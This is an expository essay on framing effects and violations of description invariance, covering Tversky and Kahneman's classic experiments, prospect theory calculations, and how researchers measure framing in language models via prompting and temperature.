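# Framing effects and violations of description invariance in humans and language models

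## What description invariance requires

Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of a decision problem should yield the same preference. Ground beef that is 80% lean is also 20% fat, so a shopper who would pay more for it when it is labelled "80% lean" than when it is labelled "20% fat" violates the principle. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) uses this example to introduce some forty years of experiments on how people respond to equivalent descriptions. Psychologists call a particular description of a decision problem a frame, and a difference in choice or judgement between equivalent descriptions a framing effect. A frame includes both the wording and how the description divides the problem into available actions, possible events and outcomes.

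### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something the chooser can do. A state is one way the relevant facts might turn out. Exactly one state is true, and the chooser does not know which. An event is a set of states. An outcome is what the chooser gets from a given act in a given state.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman work through a game in which you roll a die once. If the number is even, you receive that many dollars, and if it is odd, you pay that many. Playing and declining are the acts, the six faces are the states, and "an even number comes up" is an event. Playing means taking a prospect, which is an option that can be written as a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The outcomes here are −5, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6 dollars, each with probability 1/6, so the player gains 50 cents on average.

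Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, does not rank prospects by average money. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and ranks a prospect by the sum of those utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

Here f(s) is the outcome of prospect f in state s, p(s) is the probability of that state, and u is the utility. Suppose someone has $10 and values final wealth at its square root, so each extra dollar matters slightly less than the last. Declining the game has a utility of √10, about 3.16. Playing leaves them with 5, 7, 9, 12, 14 or 16 dollars, and the average of the square roots is about 3.18, so they play. If the same person had only $5, declining would have a utility of 2.24 and playing would average 2.06, so they would decline, even though the game still makes money on average.

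### Four principles, from the weakest to the strongest

The expected utility rule multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified this rule by deriving it from simple conditions on preferences. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman identify four substantive conditions in such derivations and rank them by normative appeal, meaning how hard it is to deny that a rational chooser should obey them.

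Cancellation has the least appeal. It requires ignoring any state in which every option gives the same outcome. Someone who prefers a bicycle to a guitar should also prefer "a bicycle if it rains tomorrow" to "a guitar if it rains tomorrow", since both options give nothing if it stays dry. The argument for cancellation is that only one state will occur, so it makes sense to compare the options state by state. Many theorists still reject it, largely because of examples like those of the economist Maurice Allais, who showed that increasing a chance from 99% to 100% affects people more than increasing it from 10% to 11%, although the two increases count equally under expected utility theory.

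Transitivity requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefer tea to cocoa. Someone who instead preferred cocoa to tea would pay a little to swap cocoa for coffee, coffee for tea, and tea for cocoa, ending up with the original drink and less money. Tversky and Kahneman think even this principle is open to question, because an option's value may depend on what the chooser turned down, as it does for people who care about regret.

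Dominance is harder to doubt. It requires choosing an option that is at least as good as the alternative in every state and better in at least one. For example, a version of the die game that pays $7 on a six and is otherwise unchanged is better than the original.

Tversky and Kahneman rank invariance first among the principles of rational choice. It requires that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". How this applies depends on who judges whether the problem is the same, and they leave that to the decision maker. Two descriptions are equivalent if the decision maker would, on reflection, view them as alternative descriptions of one problem. The decision maker should then make the same choice under both descriptions, even without reflecting.

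When experiments showed people violating cancellation and transitivity, theorists built weaker theories that dropped one or the other, hoping these would both describe how people choose and advise them how to choose. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the same approach cannot work for dominance and invariance, because a theory that permits violations of them might describe people's choices well but could no longer tell anyone how to choose.

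### Why the principle usually goes unstated

Lists of axioms seldom include invariance, because the usual way of defining an option already assumes it. The die game can also be described as one where the player pays $5 before the roll and then receives $4, $7, $2, $9, nothing or $11 as the die shows one to six. This version sounds much kinder because no roll takes money from the player. Once the fee is subtracted, though, each face gives the same gain or loss as in the original game.

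Tversky and Kahneman define a prospect as a function from states to outcomes. The two descriptions of the game assign the same final outcome to each face, so they give the same function, f. A theory whose objects are functions cannot represent a preference for the version with the fee, because that would be a preference for f over f. The same holds for theories that define options as random variables, which are numbers that depend on chance. Both kinds of theory exclude wording through their definition of an option, before any axioms apply.

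In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), the economist Kenneth Arrow calls this property extensionality, a term from logic. In logic, a set depends only on its members, so "the even faces of a die" and "two, four and six" pick out the same set. Arrow applies the same principle to choice, which should depend on the available options and not on how anyone describes them. His example is a consumer whose income doubles on the day that all prices double. If bread costs $3 and the consumer has $60, they can buy twenty loaves. At $6 and $120, they can still buy twenty loaves, or any other basket they could afford before. Economists confidently conclude that the consumer buys the same things. Arrow points out that the numbers describing the budget have changed, and that the conclusion rests on an axiom so elementary that "we hardly notice it".

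Someone still has to get from the words to the function. In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's own account of how people choose, this happens in a framing phase that comes before any valuing, and they conceded in 1992 that no formal theory of that phase existed. (Which states and outcomes belong in the description at all is a further question, one that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed under the name of small worlds.)

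Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways a chooser could avoid framing effects. One is to translate every description into a canonical representation, a single standard form, before evaluating anything. For example, a player could always subtract the fee and look at final wealth. The other is to value money and probability in strict proportion, as an actuary would. The version of the game with the fee returns $5.50 on average and costs $5, so it has the same average gain of 50 cents as the version without it, and rewording the game doesn't change that amount.

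People generally do neither. A player who counts gains and losses from the moment of the roll, and who minds a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, sees three losing faces in one version and none in the other. Tversky and Kahneman contrast this with vision. A white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks white and circular because the visual system effortlessly corrects for angle and light. Listeners likewise convert a sentence into its gist and soon forget its grammar. People do not automatically convert the options in a choice in a comparable way.

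### Which differences in wording count

Much of the research on framing does not test invariance. Kühberger follows the political scientist James Druckman in separating equivalent wordings from frames that differ in emphasis. A newspaper can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a burden on public spending. Both may be true, but they are different facts, and a reader who supports the aid after one article and opposes it after the other may have weighed the facts each one presented. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% used emphasis frames and about 20% used equivalent wordings.

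Among equivalent wordings, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish three types:

- Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble either by what is gained or by what is lost, and the experimenter records how willing people are to take the risk. The standard case is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which a programme either saves 200 of 600 people or lets 400 die.
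- Attribute framing describes one property by its good or its bad side, as with the beef, and the experimenter asks for an evaluation. No gamble need be involved.
- Goal framing presses for some action either by the benefit of taking it or by the cost of failing to take it. A leaflet might say that people who attend a screening raise their chance of early detection, or that people who stay away lower it. The experimenter measures persuasion.

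Levin and colleagues divided framing effects into types because earlier results conflicted, which they attributed to researchers using the word "framing" for several procedures. Even within these types, two logically equivalent wordings may not be information equivalent, because a speaker can convey information by choosing "half empty" over "half full".

### One frame or both

In a between-person design, each respondent sees one randomly assigned frame. For risky choices, the framing gap is the percentage of respondents who choose the safe option under gain wording minus the percentage who choose it under loss wording. If 70% choose the safe option under gain wording and 45% under loss wording, the gap is 25 points. No respondent has contradicted themselves, because each answered only once. But if the groups are alike apart from the wording, at least a quarter of respondents would have chosen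 differently under the other wording. The true share may be higher, because respondents who would choose the safe option only under loss wording offset some of those who would choose it only under gain wording.

In a within-person design, each respondent sees both frames, so researchers can observe contradictions directly. But respondents may notice that the two versions are equivalent and repeat their earlier answer to be consistent. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), who noted that most earlier studies were between-person, tried to limit this by giving 102 people both frames of all three types in two sessions a week apart. Tversky and Kahneman instead discussed the disease problem with people who had seen both versions. They report that many still wanted to give the two conflicting answers but also wanted to be consistent.

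Showing participants both frames doesn't isolate the effect of wording if something else changes too. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave 198 students two gain-worded scenarios, about a disease outbreak and a reserve fund, and then two loss-worded ones, about a storm and a wildfire. Any difference between the students' answers to the two pairs could come from the wording, the topic or the order. For the language models in the same study, they wrote each scenario in both frames, which rules out topic as an explanation.

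### How a language model "chooses"

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a temperature below one makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, while a temperature above one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score.

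To get a choice out of this, a researcher writes a prompt that labels the options A and B and asks for one letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores of the labels as something like utilities, with temperature τ as the amount of noise. If only the two labels mattered, with scores a and b, the chance of an A would be

P(A) = exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ))

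If a model scores A one point higher than B, it answers A about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of the model's preference, so researchers repeat the question. Chandramouli and Gernand told each model that it was a participant in a decision-making study, asked for "only 'A' or 'B'", and ran every condition 30 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation. They also shuffled which letter stood for the safe option, so that a preference for the letter A would not be mistaken for a preference for the safe option.

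Temperature affects what a framing experiment can detect. Suppose rewording a question cuts answer A's lead over answer B from 1 logit to 0.1. At temperature 1, the share of A answers falls from 73% to 52%. At temperature 0, the model answers A both times, so the experiment shows no effect. If the lead had instead fallen just below zero, temperature 0 would have shown a complete reversal. How much temperature matters in practice depends on the measure. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), average preferences estimated for two OpenAI models across many questions barely changed with temperature, with correlations above 0.99.

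Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, used temperature 0. They asked for a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain, and sent each wording as a separate query so that the other version was never in the model's context. For part of the material, they also ran every prompt three times and compared disagreement between frames with disagreement among repeats of the same frame. Without this comparison, ordinary variation between runs can look like a framing effect.

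Researchers also distinguish reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, from conversational models, which are trained mainly to reply directly. A single product can work both ways. Chandramouli and Gernand, for example, switched off the thinking step of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to make it answer immediately. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models, including pairs from the same family with different training, and concluded that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups.

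However, Ge and colleagues' measure of "frame consistency" compares how often a model takes an option when the stated amounts are winnings with how often it rejects that option when the same amounts are losses. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, so these are two different problems rather than two descriptions of the same problem. A strongly risk-averse chooser might take a sure $3,500 over an 80% chance of $5,000, and also accept a sure loss of $3,500 over an 80% chance of losing $5,000. Ge and colleagues would score this chooser at zero on that pair, though expected utility theory permits both choices and neither violates description invariance.

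## Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on gains and losses

Testing description invariance with gains and losses requires two wordings that describe the same final outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman published several such pairs in the 1980s and usually gave each wording to a different group. Most of their respondents were students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, and most of the questions were hypothetical.

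### The disease problem

The best-known pair comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students had to imagine the United States preparing for an unusual Asian disease with an expected death toll of 600. They chose between two programmes for fighting it, treating the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths:

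| | Gain wording (152 students) | Loss wording (155 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | "200 people will be saved": 72% | "400 people will die": 22% |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving no one: 28% | 1/3 chance that no one dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same programme. The two gambles also match, and every option saves 200 people on average. A cautious person can reasonably choose the sure option and a bolder person the gamble, but each should make the same choice under both wordings. The framing gap, however, was 50 points. With groups of this size, its standard error is about 5 points, so chance differences between the groups cannot explain it.

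A year earlier, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1980) had reported that 76% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 13% under the loss wording, a gap of 63 points. That version of the story did not call the consequences exact scientific estimates, and its loss-wording group had 169 students. They also report the reversal among university faculty and physicians, but give no percentages.

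The wording changes the reference point, the level from which people count gains and losses. As Kahneman and Tversky, in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, explain, "200 people will be saved" counts from a situation in which the disease kills all 600. "400 people will die" counts from one in which it kills nobody. (Each sure option also leaves some of the 600 people unmentioned, which complicates the claim that the two wordings say the same thing.)

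### The same money, counted from $300 or $500

In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman published a pair of problems about money in which every amount is explicit. They told 126 people to assume they were $300 richer than today, then offered them a choice between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. 72% took the sure gain. They told another 128 people to assume they were $500 richer, then offered them a choice between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Only 36% took the sure loss.

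Everyone faced the same choice once the starting bonus is added to each outcome. The sure option leaves a person $400 richer ($300 + $100, or $500 − $100), and the gamble leaves them either $300 or $500 richer, with equal chances. Yet the share of people who chose the sure option differed by 36 percentage points between the two framings.

The larger bonus does not make people who start with $500 any richer in the end, because the options take the extra $200 back. They might still feel rich enough to gamble, but Tversky and Kahneman found little or no effect on choices when they changed people's initial wealth by $200 in further questions. Respondents reacted strongly when the same $200 changed a gain into a loss.

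### Survival and mortality in lung cancer

Tversky also worked on a study of medical choices. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead:

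| | Alive: surgery | Alive: radiation | Dead: surgery | Dead: radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

Surgery kills some patients at once but leaves more alive after five years than radiation does. People can reasonably disagree about which treatment is better, depending on how they value the near and distant future. Their choice should not depend on whether they see survival or mortality figures, since subtracting either percentage from 100 gives the other. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of 247 respondents chose radiation when they saw survival figures, and 44% of 336 did when they saw mortality figures.

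The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than among patients. All of them could have subtracted from 100, so they probably didn't think to do it.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more popular when respondents knew which treatment was which, and when they saw life expectancies rather than the chances of being alive or dead at each stage. These results are weaker evidence about invariance, because naming surgery gives patients information that they don't get from an unnamed treatment, and an average length of life leaves out when the deaths occur.

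In a later experiment, *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, chose surgery more often than people who saw only mortality figures.

Describing the outcomes as deaths made people more willing to choose the riskier programme in the disease problem, but less willing to risk surgery in the lung cancer problem. People therefore do not always take risks when they face losses. The value function described below accounts for both results.

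### Taxes and wages

Tversky and Kahneman retell an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who found a similar reversal when he discussed tax policy with his students. A government can write its tax table with a childless family as the standard case and give parents an exemption, or it can use a family with two children as the standard case and charge childless families a premium.

Suppose a poor family pays $2,000 in tax without children and $1,500 with two, while a rich family pays $30,000 without children and $28,500 with two. If the childless family is the standard, poor parents get a $500 exemption and rich parents get a $1,500 exemption. Schelling's students rejected larger exemptions for the rich. If the two-child family is the standard, the childless poor pay a $500 premium and the childless rich pay a $1,500 premium, and the students favoured a larger premium for the rich.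 Both descriptions produce the same four tax bills, so the students were rejecting and supporting the same policy. Tversky and Kahneman don't say how many students took part or how many changed their minds, so we can't tell from the example how common the reversal is.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a telephone survey about wages that Kahneman ran with the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Respondents judged a company that was making a small profit during a recession with high unemployment. In one version, there was no inflation and the company cut pay by 7%. In the other, inflation was 12% and the company raised pay by only 5%. The pay cut seemed unfair or very unfair to 62% of respondents, but only 22% said this of the raise.

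These two cases are not quite identical. With prices up 12%, a worker with a 5% raise can buy 1.05/1.12 = 93.75% of what they could before, a loss of 6.25% rather than 7%. Such a small difference can hardly explain a gap of 40 points. But inflation might also change what people expect of an employer, so the survey is weaker evidence against invariance than the $300 and $500 problems. It does suggest that people are more sensitive to the numbers on a payslip than Arrow's consumer, who buys the same goods when income and prices both double.

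### How prospect theory explains the reversals

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, the chooser works out what the options are, which events matter and what counts as a gain or a loss. The wording of the problem and the chooser's habits and expectations all influence this framing. The chooser may also simplify the problem, for example by ignoring parts that the options share. In the evaluation phase, the chooser values each option as framed and picks the one with the highest value.

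For a simple prospect that gives outcome x with probability p, outcome y with probability q, and otherwise no change, the value is

V = π(p) · v(x) + π(q) · v(y)

The value function v measures how good or bad a gain or loss feels. The decision weight π(p) is how much a stated probability p counts in the choice, and it may differ from p. Expected utility theory has the same overall form, but it weights outcomes by the probabilities themselves, and the standard version applies utility to total wealth.

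Tversky and Kahneman give the value function three properties. It is zero at the reference point, so it measures changes instead of totals. It flattens in both directions, so the difference between gaining $100 and $200 feels larger than that between gaining $1,100 and $1,200, and likewise for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky found that most undergraduates in one group would not risk $10 on a coin toss unless they stood to win at least $30.

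The reference point can be earlier than the present. Tversky and Kahneman imagine someone who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If the bettor counts from the present, the possible outcomes are a gain of $140 or a loss of $10, but if the bettor counts from the start of the day, they are breaking even or a loss of $150. Because the value function is flatter far from the reference point, losing another $10 hurts less when the bettor counts from the start of the day. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

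### Working through the numbers

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on the value function:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent 0.88 makes the curve flatten as gains or losses grow, and the factor 2.25 makes it steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both numbers from choices about money, so applying them to lives only illustrates the theory. For simplicity, the calculation uses the stated probabilities without weighting them.

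Under gain wording in the disease problem:

- saving 200 for sure has a value of 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9
- the gamble has a value of 1/3 · 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8

Under loss wording:

- losing 400 for sure has a value of −2.25 · 400^0.88 ≈ −438.5
- the gamble has a value of 2/3 · (−2.25 · 600^0.88) ≈ −417.7

When the outcomes are worded as gains, the sure option is better. Saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. When the outcomes are worded as losses, the gamble is less bad. Losing 600 people is less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is less bad than losing 400 for certain.

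This reversal comes from the exponent, not from loss aversion. If the exponent were 1, the sure option and the gamble would have equal values under each wording. The loss aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both options under loss wording, so removing it doesn't change their order: the sure option is then worth −194.9 and the gamble −185.6.

Decision weights can strengthen the effect. Tversky and Kahneman think people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. If a two-thirds chance counted as only 0.6, the gamble under loss wording would have a value of about −375.9, much better than the −438.5 for the certain loss.

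The same formula reproduces the pattern in the money problems if people treat the starting bonus as already theirs. A sure gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, compared with 53.0 for an even chance of gaining $200. A sure loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, compared with −119.1 for an even chance of losing $200. If people instead added the bonus to each outcome and treated the total as a gain, both problems would give the same two values, about 194.9 for the sure option and 194.3 for the gamble.

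The flattening also explains why mortality figures made radiation more attractive. The values below come from applying the exponent to the numbers of patients, without the loss factor, which multiplies both treatments equally. With survival figures, radiation's advantage just after treatment (100 alive rather than 90) is worth 5.1, and surgery's advantage after five years (34 alive rather than 22) is worth 7.1. With mortality figures, radiation's advantage (0 deaths rather than 10) is worth 7.6, and surgery's (66 deaths rather than 78) is worth 6.3. Differences between small numbers feel larger, and the numbers just after treatment are small when deaths are counted. Nobody knows how respondents combined the three stages, but radiation's one-year advantage also rises, from 4.7 to 5.3.

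Loss aversion matters when the same difference can be described as either a gain or a loss. A shop that charges more for credit card payments can call the difference a discount for cash or a surcharge for cards. Tversky and Kahneman note that the credit card industry asked for it to be called a cash discount, since customers give up a discount more willingly than they accept a surcharge.

The theory is less clear about which payments count as losses. Kahneman and Tversky cite a study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein in which 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50. Yet only 35% refused to pay $50 for insurance against a 25% chance of losing $200. Kahneman and Tversky explain this by proposing that people see an insurance premium as the cost of protection, and that costs hurt less than losses. That is plausible, but the value function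 cannot predict when someone will see a payment as a cost, because that depends on the framing phase, which has no formal theory.

### Why utility and regret cannot explain the reversals

Could someone explain the same choices with a more complicated utility function? Suppose that the utility of an outcome depends only on how many people die, and write u(400) for the utility of 400 deaths. Someone who strictly prefers the sure option under gain wording must have

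u(400) > 1/3 · u(0) + 2/3 · u(600)

Someone who strictly prefers the gamble under loss wording must have

u(400) < 1/3 · u(0) + 2/3 · u(600)

No utility function, whatever its shape, can satisfy both preferences, because the two wordings describe the same numbers of deaths with the same probabilities. The money problems produce the same contradiction. If W is the person's wealth today, one preference requires u(W + 400) to be greater than the average of u(W + 300) and u(W + 500), and the other requires it to be smaller.

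Theories that replace the expected utility formula and drop cancellation to accommodate Allais's examples don't explain why the wording changes people's choices either. They still value options by their final outcomes and probabilities, which are the same under both wordings.

If choices depend only on final outcomes, differences between people cannot explain the result. Some people may like risk more than others, but random assignment should put similar mixtures of them in each group. People who are indifferent between the options might choose at random, but then about the same share should choose the sure option in both groups. Something other than the final outcomes must affect the choice for wording to change the shares as it did.

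In 1982, David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed regret theory, in which people care about both what they receive from the option they chose and what they would have received from the one they turned down.

Regret theory cannot explain the $300 and $500 problems. If the gamble is decided by a coin toss, with heads as the good result, someone who takes the sure option ends up $400 richer either way. On heads they miss an extra $100, and on tails they are glad to have avoided ending up $100 worse off. This is true under both wordings, so Tversky and Kahneman conclude that regret theory must predict the same choice for both. A defender could say that missing a gain feels different from suffering an avoidable loss of the same size, but this defense depends on a reference point to separate gains from losses.

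### What the groups show about individuals

In the experiments on the disease, money and lung cancer problems, each person saw only one wording. The results therefore show that wording changes how a group chooses, but not which people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

In the disease problem, between 50% and 72% of people would have switched from the sure option under gain wording to the gamble under loss wording. The lower bound is the framing gap, and the upper bound is the share who chose the sure option under gain wording. Up to 22% could have switched in the other direction. The published percentages are therefore consistent with anywhere from 50% to 94% of people answering inconsistently.

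Prospect theory does not settle the matter, because it does not predict that everyone reverses. Tversky and Kahneman say that some people's preferences do not fit the usual value function. They point out, about another pair of gambles, that their theory predicts which way a group will shift, but not that every person in it will reverse. The worked calculation likewise uses particular numbers for one person. Someone whose exponent is 1 would be indifferent under both wordings, and someone whose curve bends the other way would reverse in the opposite direction.

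Kahneman and Tversky say that the inconsistency remains when the same people answer both versions of the disease problem within a few minutes, but they give no percentages. They give numbers for another pair of questions, which 132 undergraduates answered with a short unrelated problem in between. One question was whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $95 and a 90% chance of losing $5. The other was whether they would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100. Subtracting the price of the ticket makes the two offers identical.

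Of the 132 students, 55 (42%) answered inconsistently. Of these, 42 rejected the gamble but bought the ticket, and 13 did the reverse. The overall acceptance rates differed by only 22 percentage points (29 students), because the 13 offset some of the 42. The wording may not explain all 55 inconsistent answers, however. If the 13 were unsure and answered at random, about 13 of the 42 probably did too, which would leave roughly 29 students whose answers changed because of the wording.

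## Experiments in which wording hides the better option

Someone who gives opposite answers to the two versions of the disease problem is inconsistent, but it is not obvious which answer they should give up. Tversky and Kahneman also wrote problems in which one option is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Everyone in their experiments chose that option when the wording made its advantage easy to see, but most missed it when the same options appeared in another form.

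### Two decisions at once

Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to read both of these decisions before answering either:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | A: gain $240 (84% chose this) | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| Decision 2 | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

In all, 73% chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. But the students were going to receive the sum of their two choices:

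- A and D give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760
- B and C give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D together, with $10 more in either case. When another 86 people saw the two combined options instead of the four separate ones, all of them chose B and C.

B and C together stochastically dominate A and D. For any sum of money, they give at least as good a chance of finishing with that sum or more, and for some sums a better chance. They are therefore the better choice for anyone who cares only about the amounts and their probabilities. They can still turn out worse on a given occasion, because the two gambles are independent. If B paid nothing when D would have cost nothing, A and D would have left the person with more money.

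Prospect theory predicts that people will choose A and D if they value each decision separately, because its value function favours sure gains and risky losses. The students apparently did value them separately, even though they saw both decisions together and only needed to add the amounts. The result changed little when real money was at stake. Tversky and Kahneman divided the amounts by 50, told 126 new respondents that one in ten would play for real, and added a third decision with only gains so that the whole set would pay a positive return. In this version, 60% still chose A and D, and 6% chose B and C.

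Tversky and Kahneman think people usually consider only the direct consequences of the act at hand, which is easier than considering everything they own. Sometimes people include a little more, as in another question about buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total. Respondents could save $5 on the calculator by driving 20 minutes to another branch of the store. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% said they would make the trip, but only 29% said so when the prices were swapped. The trip saves $5 out of $140 in both cases, but respondents seem to have compared the saving with the price of the calculator alone.

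### The marble lotteries

In the concurrent decisions, people have to add things up to find the better option. In a pair of lotteries that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1986, they have to take things apart. Each lottery is a box of marbles, and the colour of a randomly drawn marble determines the payment. 88 people saw this version:

| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
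| Lottery A | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| Lottery B | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

B pays more on green, costs less on blue and is otherwise the same. All 88 chose it. Another 124 people saw the same lotteries after Tversky and Kahneman had merged colours with equal payoffs, blue with yellow in A and red with green in B:

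| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A, merged | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| Lottery B, merged | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

Now 58% chose A, which pays $2.55 on average, over B, which pays $2.75, although participants knew that one in ten of them would play the lottery they picked. Most also gave A the higher cash value in a separate question.

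In the merged table, A seems to have a large advantage on green, which wins $30 in A's box and loses $10 in B's, while B's advantages on red and yellow are only one percentage point each. This comparison is misleading because the green marbles in the two boxes no longer correspond to each other. Merging also leaves A with two ways to win and one to lose, and B with one way to win and two to lose. Tversky and Kahneman add that people give small probabilities too much weight, so separate 6% and 1% chances of winning count for more than a single 7% chance.

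### Certainty that depends on an earlier draw

A third set of problems changes how the description arranges the chance events. Tversky and Kahneman offered a choice between $30 and a riskier $45 in three versions:

| Version | $30 option | $45 option | Chose the $30 option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $30 for sure | 80% chance of $45 | 78% of 77 |
| Reduced chances | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% of 81 |
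| Two-stage | As in the simple version, but only after a first stage with a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing | As in the simple version, after the same first stage | 74% of 85 |

Players of the two-stage game must choose before it starts. They have a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, so the "sure" $30 is a 25% chance of $30, and the other option is a 20% chance of $45 (0.25 × 0.80). These are the same options as in the version with reduced chances, but people answered the two-stage game much as they answered the simple version.

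Expected utility theory requires the same choice in all three versions. If u(0) = 0 and someone prefers the sure $30, then u(30) > 0.8 · u(45), and dividing by four gives 0.25 · u(30) > 0.2 · u(45). Switching choices between the simple version and the one with reduced chances violates cancellation, as Allais discovered. Switching between the reduced chances and the two-stage game violates invariance, because only the description differs. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudo-certainty effect. They propose that people ignore the chance that the game ends early, since both options then pay nothing, and so treat the $30 as certain.

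Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that each version went to a different group, but in 1986 that the same respondents answered all three. The unequal group sizes fit the 1981 account. Tversky and Kahneman also gave all three versions, without payment, to another 205 people, of whom 54% chose the $30 option in the simple version, 24% with reduced chances and 55% in the two-stage game. The last two versions are equivalent, but the published counts show that 104 people answered them differently, with 83 choosing the $30 option only in the two-stage game and 21 only with reduced chances. If those 21 were careless, and another 21 were careless in the opposite direction, the description changed the choices of about 62 people, or 30%.

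Regret could also explain the effect. Someone who gambles in the second stage and loses knows that they could have had $30, whereas someone who loses the 20% gamble can't be sure that the other option would have paid. Tversky and Kahneman therefore arranged the winning events so that the opportunities for regret were the same in every version, but the effect was just as strong.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in 72 physicians at a meeting of the California Medical Association, whom they asked to choose a treatment for a 40-year-old man with a tumour. A moderate treatment guaranteed 18 years of normal life, and a radical one gave an 80% chance of 30 years and a 20% chance of imminent death. Sixty-five percent chose the moderate treatment. When the chances of survival were 25% for the moderate treatment and 20% for the radical one, 32% chose it. In a third case, the tumour had a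 25% chance of being treatable, and if it was, the moderate treatment was certain to work and the radical one had an 80% chance. The overall chances are the same as in the second case, but 68% chose the moderate treatment.

Neither treatment is better for every patient, so these answers are inconsistent, but they don't show which choice was the mistake. A seller could use similar changes in wording to make protection look more complete than it is. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. Likewise, an insurance policy that covers fire but not flood can be described as full protection against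 fire or as a partial reduction in the risk of losing the property.

### When people obey the axioms

Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people generally obey the axioms of rational choice when it is easy to see that the axioms apply, and often violate them when it is not. Everyone obeyed dominance when they saw the two sums, or the marbles colour by colour. Most people also obey cancellation in the two-stage game, because its description sets apart the event that makes no difference. They violate it once someone has multiplied the probabilities through. (Savage had already reworded Allais's problem to make cancellation look compelling.)

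Theories that drop cancellation allow this violation, but cannot explain why it disappears when the same gamble has two stages. The economist Mark Machina called prospect theory unacceptable as a description of behaviour because it allows violations of stochastic dominance, but Tversky and Kahneman reply that people do violate it.

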